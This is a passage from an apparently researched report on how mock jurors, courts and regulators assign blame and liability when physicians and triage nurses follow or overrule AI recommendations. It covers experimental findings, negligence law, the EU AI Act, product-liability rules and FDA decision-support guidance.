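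Participants read a page of text alone and answer a few questions, whereas real jurors hear rival experts, argue with one another and know that someone may have to pay damages. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although the verdict each side expects affects the settlement. The malpractice vignettes also all end in harm, so outcome bias may make every physician look worse. Two versions with the same harm can still be compared, but the overall level of blame is hard to interpret.

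### Following or overruling advice on a drug dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first experiment on physicians' liability for using AI. In March 2020, US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician routinely consulted an approved AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability. Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, the main analysis covers the 1,356 who passed checks that they had understood the story, but the results were similar with everyone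 included.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

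| Sample | Standard dose, AI followed | Standard dose, AI overruled | High dose, AI followed | High dose, AI overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", which must be a misprint on a scale that ends at 7.

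Participants seem to have given physicians credit for choosing the standard dose and for agreeing with the AI. In the 2020 sample, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose added 0.68. Physicians who accepted standard advice got both credits, so they scored 1.90 points higher than those who rejected it and got neither. When the advice was non-standard, physicians could get only one of the two credits, and accepting the advice scored 0.54 points higher than rejecting it.

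In the 2023 sample of US adults, agreeing with the AI raised a physician's rating by 0.42 points and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Accepting standard advice therefore raised the rating by 0.71 points compared with rejecting it, while accepting non-standard advice raised it by only 0.13, a difference that could easily be chance. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that following the AI protects a physician when it recommends standard care, and that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice are "statistically equivalent". Their equivalence test was lenient, since it only had to rule out differences larger than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71 they counted as protection. The confidence interval is more informative, and it suggests that accepting non-standard advice raises the rating by at most about 0.4 points.

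The pattern held in the United States, but the credit for agreeing with the AI fell to about a third of its earlier size. Tobia and colleagues had instead expected the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. The two experiments recruited people through different survey companies, which may explain some of the fall. Still, the 2020 figures probably exaggerate how much a physician would suffer today for overruling a system.

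The German public gave only about 0.2 points for agreeing with the AI and about 0.3 for the standard dose. The German physicians were more lenient overall, gave about 0.5 points for agreement, and showed no significant preference for the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues think the physicians considered both the AI's advice and the standard dose, as the public did. A simpler reading is that the physicians cared mainly about agreement with the AI, but 248 people are too few to settle this.

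Only one of the sixteen averages in the table is below 4, the midpoint of the scale. In nearly every version, participants leaned, on average, towards thinking that a reasonable physician could have done the same. The ratings show which choice is safer for physicians, but not how often they would lose in court.

In triage, the nearest equivalent to standard care is the Emergency Severity Index. Suppose a patient with a cut and a sore wrist is level 3 on the index, but a tool recommends level 4. If people judged nurses as they judged this physician, a nurse who followed the tool would gain credit for agreeing with it and lose about as much for departing from the index.

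### Missing what the AI found

Two experiments tested whether mock jurors would hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality that an AI had detected. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed in a stroke patient and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

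In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had not. Compared with having no AI, agreeing with a wrong system therefore reduced blame for the radiologist only slightly, while overruling a correct one increased it much more.

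Bernstein calls this the "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, only a third sided with the patient after learning how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. According to Brown University, people who know that AI makes mistakes are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. Most of the Copenhagen dispatchers' alerts were false, and someone who knew that would probably think better of a dispatcher who had dismissed a real one.

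The second experiment comes from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Bernstein and four colleagues gave 282 people the case of a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

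Among participants who read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) said that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 74 of 140 (53%) among those who read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan alone and then again with the AI's result. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but its true size could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the second reading may have removed most of the extra blame.

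It is unclear why the participants judged a radiologist who looked twice more favorably. They may have valued the independent first opinion, or thought that looking twice showed more care. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

Deliberation could make the difference larger. Suppose that 12 jurors were a random sample of such participants and that the initial majority always won. With one reading, about 95% of juries would start with a majority against the radiologist, compared with about 47% with two. Real juries don't always follow the initial majority, but the calculation shows that a moderate change in individual opinions can have a large effect on verdicts.

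### Blame for developers and hospitals

Jurors in these experiments could only find for or against the radiologist. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, let people hold several parties responsible at once. They surveyed 1,653 Germans about a scenario in which a patient, Maria, had a cancer screening scan, and either an AI or a colleague advised her physician on whether there was a tumour. The advice was right or wrong, and the physician followed it or did not, in all four combinations. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 to 6.

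When an AI gave the advice and the diagnosis was wrong, participants held the physician almost equally responsible whether she had followed wrong advice or overruled correct advice. When the adviser was human, they held her slightly more responsible for overruling correct advice (5.23) than for following wrong advice (4.97), a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

The other parties' responsibility depended much more on what the physician had done. Participants rated the developers' responsibility at 3.56 when she followed the AI's wrong advice and 1.14 when she overruled its correct advice. The ratings for the AI itself were 2.72 and 0.87. Participants blamed the developers more when she followed the wrong advice, but they did not blame her less. If a nurse follows a faulty triage tool, the public may also blame its maker, but she should not expect people to blame her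 less as a result.

Participants assigned less total responsibility to the humans when the adviser was an AI. After a wrong diagnosis, the total was 13.70, compared with 15.77 when the adviser was a colleague. The difference arises mainly because the version with an AI has one fewer person to blame, although Krügel and colleagues interpret it as a responsibility gap in the eyes of the public. Averaged over all the scenarios, participants held the physician and the hospital's management each slightly more responsible when an AI had given the advice, and they held the developers more responsible than the people who had trained the colleague.

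When a physician followed wrong advice, participants blamed the hospital's management more if the advice came from an AI (3.19 points) than if it came from a colleague (2.37). *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. People held a hospital more responsible, and said they were more likely to complain or take legal action, when an AI was involved in the harm than when a physician had acted alone. They reacted less negatively if the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

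A hospital might conclude that it should make its nurses look as involved as possible. If the nurses had no real influence over the result, this would reassure the public for a bad reason. It could also turn the nurses into what Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

### A machine or a person as partner

Elish's argument draws on accidents and newspaper reports. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. In each experiment's story, a bank team of either two people or one person and an AI made a harmful mistake with a loan, such as discriminating against an applicant. The story did not say which member had caused the mistake.

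People held the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI than when the partner was human. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy, because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise than a human partner.

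This is some of the best experimental support for the crumple zone, but it is indirect. Nobody in these stories followed or overruled a recommendation, and the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses. In the German medical survey, which they did preregister, replacing a colleague with an AI raised the physician's responsibility rating from 5.02 to 5.22, only about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The difference may be larger in the bank story because it leaves open who made the mistake, while Maria's physician clearly had the final decision.

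Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*) let participants spend some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly, because merely saying that someone is responsible costs nothing. Before acting, some of these people had read advice from an AI or a human to be selfish or considerate.

Participants punished selfish people who had received no advice less harshly than those who had ignored considerate advice, but more harshly than those who had followed selfish advice. They thought people were more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but did not punish them more.

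The order matches the brain-bleed experiment, in which ignoring good advice drew the most blame, having no advice drew less, and following bad advice drew the least. It is reassuring that the order holds when real money is at stake. However, a person who keeps money after being told to share it has probably acted badly on purpose, while a clinician who overrules a correct alert has usually made an honest mistake.

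### How responsible overseers feel

A clinician's own sense of responsibility may influence her as much as the risk of blame from others. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how a person's sense of responsibility changes when a system limits their options. They asked 274 people to watch ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each, the drone got into difficulty, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI had disabled those it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with four, two or only one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

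Participants with one available action felt significantly less responsible for the crash than the others did, even though they could have rejected that action. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six actions. Participants with one action did not hold the system's developer more responsible instead. They also made better decisions than the other groups in the first nine videos, because the AI always left them the right action.

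The result suggests that a nurse who can only accept or object to a triage level may feel little responsibility for it. A nurse who can move the level up or down by one would probably feel as responsible as one who can choose any level, perhaps even when the level she thinks is right is more than one step away. But the participants were members of the public using a simulated drone, and they rated their own responsibility. The experiment does not show whether a patient's family or a jury would take the restriction into account.

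### The four outcomes compared

The next table brings together the experiments in which a clinician followed or overruled advice. For the drug-dose studies, it averages the two doses and counts advice as wrong if following it harmed the patient, and as correct if rejecting it harmed the patient.

| Experiment and measure | Follows correct | Follows wrong | Overrules correct | Overrules wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
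| Drug dose, US adults 2020: reasonableness, 1–7 | Not tested | 5.4 | 4.2 | Not tested |
| Drug dose, US adults 2023 | Not tested | 5.3 | 4.9 | Not tested |
| Drug dose, German adults | Not tested | 5.0 | 4.8 | Not tested |
| Drug dose, German physicians | Not tested | 6.1 | 5.6 | Not tested |
| Brain bleed, *NEJM AI*: sided with patient | Not tested | 50% | Almost 75% | Not tested |
| Brain bleed, *Nature Health*: duty of care not met | Not tested | Not tested | 75% (one reading), 53% (two) | Not tested |
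| Tumour, Germany: physician's responsibility, 0–6 | 5.09 | Almost the same as for overruling correct advice | Almost the same as for following wrong advice | 5.37 |

Only Krügel and colleagues tested cases in which the clinician got the diagnosis right, where responsibility means credit rather than blame. Physicians got slightly more credit for overruling a wrong AI than for following a correct one. This suggests that a triage nurse who overrules a wrong level 3 recommendation will get some recognition, but not much more than a colleague who agrees with a correct level 2.

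None of these experiments tested whom people blame when a clinician makes the right choice and the patient suffers anyway, which is common in emergency care. Results for such cases might be quite different from those in the table, since a family could accuse a nurse of ignoring the computer even if the computer was wrong. The experiments also didn't include harm like Olga's, where overruling the system hurts someone else in the queue.

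The table also shows conflicting results. In the experiments on reasonableness or liability, people judged overruling a correct system more harshly than following a wrong one, although the difference was small in the German public. In the experiment on moral responsibility, there was almost no difference when the adviser was an AI. The different questions may explain this, because someone can think that Maria's physician is fully responsible for a wrong diagnosis and also that the mistake was reasonable. The physician's scores in that experiment were also near the top of the scale in every version, which left little room for a difference. The participants were also German, like the group that gave the least credit for agreeing with an AI about the drug dose.

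### The incentive to defer

If people punish overruling a correct system more than following a wrong one, a clinician can protect herself by deferring. Suppose she cares only about avoiding blame. Let $q$ be the probability, in her opinion, that the recommendation is wrong, $B_f$ the blame for following a wrong recommendation and $B_o$ the blame for overruling a correct one. If both mistakes cause equal and equally visible harm, she will overrule the system only when

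$$q > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_f}$$

If both mistakes bring equal blame, a clinician trying to minimize blame overrules the system whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right, which is also best for the patient when both mistakes are equally harmful. With the brain-bleed figures, where blame is 75 for wrongly overruling and 50 for wrongly following, the threshold rises to 60%, so she would follow a system she thought had a 55% chance of being wrong. If reading the scan twice reduced the blame for wrongly overruling to 53, the threshold would be about 51%, and she would have almost no incentive to follow a system she thought was probably wrong.

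These figures are only an illustration, because they compare a correct alarm with a wrong all-clear, not two responses to the same recommendation. But they suggest that the incentive is moderate. It would affect undecided clinicians but should not affect one who is nearly certain that the system is wrong.

Participants in these experiments also assign blame only after harm has occurred. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's risk of liability depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed as well as on how a jury would react afterwards. A physician who is extremely confident that the advice will hurt the patient can usually protect herself best by rejecting it, since an unharmed patient has little to sue over.

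None of these experiments shows that clinicians defer more because they expect such blame. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did not behave as though they feared liability. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who complied with a sepsis alert she thought was wrong, feared being disciplined by her employer, not being judged by a jury.

In triage, a nurse's incentive to follow the system would depend on whether she wants to rate the patient as more or less urgent than it recommends. If the system recommends level 2, she enters 3 and the patient then collapses, the record shows that she ignored a correct warning, like the radiologists in the brain-bleed cases. If the system recommends level 3 and she wants to enter 2, overriding it is safer for her than following it. Even if the system turns out to be right, nobody is likely to trace other patients' longer waits to her. If she leaves the patient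 at level 3 and he collapses, she could still be blamed, just as half the mock jurors found against a radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI.

A nurse who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore accept the system's urgent recommendations and overrule many of the others. Her department would probably see more overtriage. Because she would overrule the system often, a manager who looked only at the override rate would see no sign of defensive deference.

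## Legal liability for following or overruling

To win compensation, a patient has to prove more than that the nurse chose the wrong triage level. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, the usual claim is for negligence, which has four parts:

1. Duty: the nurse had to take reasonable care of this patient.
2. Breach: she fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional in the circumstances.
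3. Causation: her breach caused the injury.
4. Harm: the patient suffered an injury that the law compensates.

The claim fails if any one of these is missing.

### The four steps at a triage desk

A duty of care is seldom disputed once a patient has checked in. In 2010, a man with a head injury went to an emergency department in south London, where a receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes, and bleeding inside his skull caused permanent brain damage. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital trust had owed him a duty from the moment he was booked in, and that the misleading information breached it. A kiosk that gave patients wrong information could raise the same issue, although no algorithm was involved in this case.

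Whether a triage nurse breached their duty of care depends on what a reasonable triage nurse would have done with the same information in the same few minutes. Assigning the wrong triage level is not in itself a breach. If it were, the nurses in the Californian study by Sax and colleagues would have breached their duty in almost a third of visits. Courts usually hear from expert witnesses about what competent nurses do, but those witnesses know how the case ended, so outcome bias can affect their judgment.

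Causation is often the hardest thing to prove in a case about delay. Suppose that Fiona, the nurse who followed a wrong level 3, was careless and her patient died. Suppose also that 75 of every 100 such patients survive if treated immediately and 60 survive if they wait. Of the 40 who die after waiting, immediate treatment would have saved 15. The probability that the delay killed this patient is therefore 15/40, or 37.5%. The traditional rule requires a probability above 50%, so his family would lose. In general, a delay has to more than double the risk of death before a family can win on these statistics alone.

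Some US states soften this rule by compensating patients for the lost chance itself. The delay lowered the chance of survival for Fiona's patient by 15 percentage points, so his family might receive about 15% of full damages. The highest court in England rejected this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a case about a late cancer diagnosis.

### Negligence in each of the four outcomes

A nurse who follows a correct recommendation has usually met the standard of care, even if the patient later deteriorates. But her duty of care continues while the patient is in the waiting room, and she could still be negligent if she ignores him when he says his chest pain is getting worse, for example.

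If Fiona follows a wrong recommendation, the main dispute will be about whether she breached her duty of care. She saw a breathless patient with no other worrying signs, and a reasonable nurse could have entered level 3. If she had also seen grey, clammy skin, she would probably be in breach, because a reasonable nurse would not disregard that sign. The recommendation would be relevant evidence in both cases, but it would not excuse her from looking at the patient.

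When a nurse overrules a correct recommendation by assigning a less urgent level and the patient collapses, the patient's lawyer will present the recommendation as a warning the nurse ignored. Her best defence is a specific reason for the override, such as a fast heart rate that settled with rest. The system's record of false alarms may also help her.

Overruling the algorithm to upgrade a patient is much less likely to lead to a successful claim. The hospital also owed a duty to the woman with a heart attack who had to wait because Olga had upgraded a man with bronchitis. But she would have to learn why she had waited, prove that no reasonable nurse would have upgraded him, and show that the delay probably caused the damage to her heart, and few patients could do all three.

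A nurse who overrules a wrong recommendation normally prevents the harm, so there is nothing to sue over. If her correction does not go far enough, though, the patient may still suffer from the delay and have a claim. She can point out that her decision was closer to the right one than the software's, but a court would compare her with a reasonable nurse.

### Standard care as the dividing line

In the best-known legal analysis of medical AI, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) distinguished eight scenarios by whether the AI recommends standard or non-standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician accepts it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that physicians would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care and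 an injury resulted. The table applies that rule, assuming that every wrong choice injures the patient.

| Recommendation | Physician follows | Physician overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for the patient | No injury | Injury, liability |
| Standard care, wrong for the patient | Injury, no liability | No injury |
| Non-standard care, right for the patient | No injury | Injury, no liability |
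| Non-standard care, wrong for the patient | Injury, liability | No injury |

The physician is liable in two of the four scenarios that end in injury. In both, she departed from standard care, once by rejecting the AI's advice and once by accepting it. She is never liable for giving standard care, even when the AI correctly advised something else. By contrast, the mock jurors in the drug-dose experiments gave physicians credit for agreeing with the AI as well as for giving standard care.

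A physician who wants to avoid liability is safest using AI as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions she would have made anyway. Price and colleagues see this as a problem because it discourages physicians from using AI where it could improve on current practice. HealthExec adds that a physician who rejects an AI's advice to follow established guidelines, because she wants to tailor treatment to the patient, takes a greater legal risk if the patient is then harmed.

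In triage, the department's scale is the closest thing to standard care. If the scale puts a patient with a cut and a sore wrist at level 3 and the tool recommends level 4, a nurse who enters 3 is legally safe. If she enters 4 and the patient turns out to have a more serious injury, she will have to explain why she departed from the scale.

The scheme fits triage less well when the scale leaves room for judgment. At decision point D, for example, one competent nurse could assign level 2 and another level 3 to the same patient with a fast heart rate, and both could meet the standard of care. A recommendation of either level would be standard care, so a nurse could follow or overrule it without liability as long as she had assessed the patient properly.

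Price and colleagues also reasoned from general principles, because there was essentially no case law on medical AI when they wrote. English courts have had little chance to test such reasoning either, since NHS Resolution has only just received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### How the standard could move

The standard of care can change to include a new tool. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told MDedge that AI might one day be standard for detecting blood clots in the lung. A physician who missed a clot without using it could then be at legal risk, he said, but medicine had not reached that stage. Medical Economics (2025) reports that Sara Gerke's research team held focus groups with 18 US and European surgeons. The surgeons did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, but many expected that to change.

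Price and colleagues think courts will probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for non-standard care well before they hold physicians liable for rejecting its advice. If so, there would be a period when a triage nurse could safely choose either the scale's level or the tool's, provided good evidence supported the tool.

Once most hospitals use such tools, a nurse who never looks at the recommendation may be in breach of her duty of care. She would still not be obliged to follow it. A reasonable nurse would read it, compare it with what she sees and overrule it when she has good reason to. The duty to follow the recommendation could remain weak even if the duty to consult it became strong, especially if research continued to show that nurses can see things the software cannot detect.

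A hospital could be liable for lacking a triage tool even before most hospitals have one. In 1928, two American tugboats without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few other tugs carried receivers, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts are generally more willing to let the medical profession set its own standards. A plaintiff would also need convincing evidence that the triage tool improves patients' outcomes, and accuracy figures alone would not be enough.

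Hospitals can also influence the standard of care through their own policies. In many US courts, a patient's lawyer may use an internal policy as evidence of what reasonable staff should have done, although the policy is not conclusive. If a hospital tells nurses to record a reason for every override, failing to record one will look bad in court, even if the nurse had a reason. The rule may therefore help create evidence against the hospital, even if a manager wrote it to protect the hospital.

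### Who may have to pay

A nurse is liable for her own carelessness, but her employer or its insurer usually pays. Courts compare her with other triage nurses, not with physicians. A finding of negligence can still damage her career and may bring her before her licensing board.

An emergency physician can be liable for his own conduct, for instance if a nurse tells him she distrusts a triage level of 3 and he refuses to look at the patient. He is not automatically liable for a mistake by a nurse whom the hospital employs. If the hospital lets only physicians approve certain overrides, he will make more of these decisions, including some about patients he has not seen.

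The hospital can be liable in two ways. The first is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work. So if Fiona acted reasonably, neither she nor the hospital is liable for her decision.

The second is the hospital's own negligence in choosing, testing or monitoring the tool. Medical Economics lists validation, staff training and auditing among a hospital's duties. If the committee set the cut-off at 10% when the hospital's own view of the harms supported 5%, a patient with an 8% risk could argue that a careful committee would have placed him at level 2. He would not need to show that the nurse did anything wrong, but he would need the committee's minutes and an expert to explain the cut-off, which makes this claim more expensive than one against the nurse.

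The maker may be liable if the product is defective. A single wrong recommendation does not prove a defect, since even a well-designed tool is sometimes wrong. The company that hid its software's failure with beta blockers has a much weaker defense.

Suing the maker of a triage algorithm is difficult in the United States, partly because courts have often doubted that software counts as a product under product liability law. Under the learned intermediary rule, a maker of drugs or devices can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their clinicians. Federal law also blocks many state claims over devices approved through the strictest federal review, although it generally allows claims over devices cleared because they resemble existing ones.

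Gerke told Medical Economics that physicians and hospitals currently bear the liability. Contracts can shift more of it onto hospitals. If a hospital agrees to reimburse a software company for damages, the patient can still sue the company, but the hospital will ultimately pay. A hospital's lawyers should therefore read the indemnity clause before staff start using the software.

### The AI Act and its postponed dates

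The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them, and regulators can fine those that fail to comply. Most of the relevant duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act does not give an injured patient a right to compensation.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) sets out the high-risk uses, which include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", software that classifies emergency calls, and software that sets priorities for sending ambulances. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the draft treats a system that prioritises emergency department patients as high-risk even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. Tools that only manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls are outside the category.

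The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve the result of a task a person has already finished. An alert-only triage tool would probably not qualify, even though the nurse assigns a level before any alert appears. The Commission's example of an exempt system is a writing assistant that polishes a manager's completed evaluation without changing the outcome, whereas a triage alert is meant to change the level. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically assessing an individual's health.

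The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

A triage tool could fall under either date. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the product route applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess it. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer interviewed in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026), puts the threshold for medical devices at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest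 of the EU's main risk classes. The draft places triage systems that meet these conditions under the product route, which points to August 2028.

Most tools that predict illness in individual patients would probably qualify, since EU device law counts prediction as a medical purpose. A system that needs no independent assessment would have to comply by December 2027. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

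The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the cut-off for this exemption has moved along with the new dates. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so how long a triage tool stays exempt may depend on whether the hospital counts as a public authority. A private hospital could in principle keep using an unchanged older tool indefinitely without these duties.

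### What European hospitals will have to do

Once the duties apply, Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also have the power to override the output in any particular situation.

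That last requirement is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets a nurse move only one level from the recommendation. A hospital could reply that a physician can go further, and that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". That is reasonable if the physician is available within minutes, but not if the patient has to wait an hour.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use and notify the maker if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. A nurse like Melissa Beebe, who believed she needed a physician's approval to override an alert, could not usefully serve as the responsible overseer. The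 hospital would have to give her the authority to override alerts or name someone who has it.

Whether or not this kind of oversight improves decisions, the articles could help patients and nurses in liability disputes, because either could cite a duty the hospital missed as evidence that it had been careless.

### Defective software in the European Union

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives patients a right to compensation. The maker of a defective product is liable for death or injury without proof that it was careless, and software, including AI, expressly counts as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

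A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but the directive helps in two ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.

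Both rules would help a patient who cannot find out why a triage tool recommended level 3.

Under the directive, if a nurse follows a defective system, the maker's liability to the patient is not reduced even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the injury. If the nurse should have noticed the patient's grey skin and the software was also defective, the patient could recover full compensation from the maker, which could then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. If a nurse overrules a system that was working properly, there is normally no defect, and the patient has to rely on a negligence claim.

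Courts can also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. Because of the postponement, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cannot support this presumption until December 2027 or August 2028. A patient injured by a new triage tool in early 2027 could rely on existing rules for medical devices, but not on Article 14 of the Act.

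In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to prove that a person's fault had led to a harmful AI output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The directive would have done little for patients harmed by a nurse's triage decision, because its introductory text excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a human then decided. The proposal assumed that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in ordinary ones, which is doubtful when a nurse cannot say how far a number on the screen influenced her.

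### When US regulators treat the software as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
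2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, which includes a registered nurse.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

A tool that uses one set of vital signs taken on arrival would probably meet the first two conditions, since the FDA does not generally treat routine measurements at a single visit as a pattern. It is less certain to meet the third, which requires that the software not give a specific directive, because a single recommended triage level with an "accept" button comes close to one.

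The fourth condition is the main obstacle. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails it because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning, and adds that urgency increases automation bias. Its examples of regulated devices include a program that raises an alarm for possible sepsis and a stroke triage algorithm that indicates whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre. Emergency department triage tools therefore probably count as devices too. A plain-language explanation like TriageGO's would not change this, because the nurse would still lack the time to assess it.

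This reading can be challenged because the guidance is not binding and none of the four conditions in the statute concerns time. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved its time limit from the third condition to the fourth without defining which decisions are time-critical. A maker might argue that choosing between levels 4 and 5 is not urgent, but a nurse uses the same tool to find the patients who cannot wait, and she does not know in advance who they are.

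Lawyers on both sides could use the FDA's guidance, although it does not set the standard of care. If a company sold its triage tool as unregulated software, it did so on the basis that nurses would not rely primarily on the tool's recommendations. A patient could therefore argue that a nurse who accepted a recommendation without reviewing it had misused the tool. The nurse could reply that the FDA doubts anyone in her position has time for such a review. Her argument seems the better one, and it would shift attention to the hospital that gave her a tool whose recommendations she could not check.

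### Discrimination rules and professional boards

A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act also required hospitals that receive US federal funds to address bias in patient-care decision tools. From May 2025, they had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule did not prohibit these inputs. TriageGO uses age and sex, which can both be medically relevant. But a hospital would find it hard to show reasonable efforts if it had never asked the maker how well the tool worked for older patients or for women.

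State law may protect a nurse who refuses to follow an alert. Texas, for example, forbids employers to discipline a nurse for refusing an act that would violate her professional duties, if she explains her reason when she refuses. Legislators did not write this protection with algorithms in mind. It fits a refusal to give dangerous fluids better than a disagreement over whether a patient is triage level 3 or 4, because the nurse would struggle to show that assigning the recommended level would have breached her duties.

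Professional regulators expect clinicians to account for their decisions whether they follow or overrule a recommendation. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, advised in 2024 that a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Merely carrying out the recommendation may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it.

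This advice is for physicians, and separate boards license nurses. But both kinds of board can generally discipline a clinician even when nobody was hurt, so a nurse who accepts every recommendation without looking at her patients could lose her licence before any of them has grounds to sue for negligence.

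## Ways to divide the decision between person and system

Much of the law on medical AI is based on the assumption that clinicians can recognise and overrule wrong recommendations. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot do this, and that rules based on the assumption do harm. If he is right, giving the nurse the final decision is not enough, and a hospital also has to decide which cases she handles, when she sees the system's advice and who checks the result.

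### Green's case against human oversight

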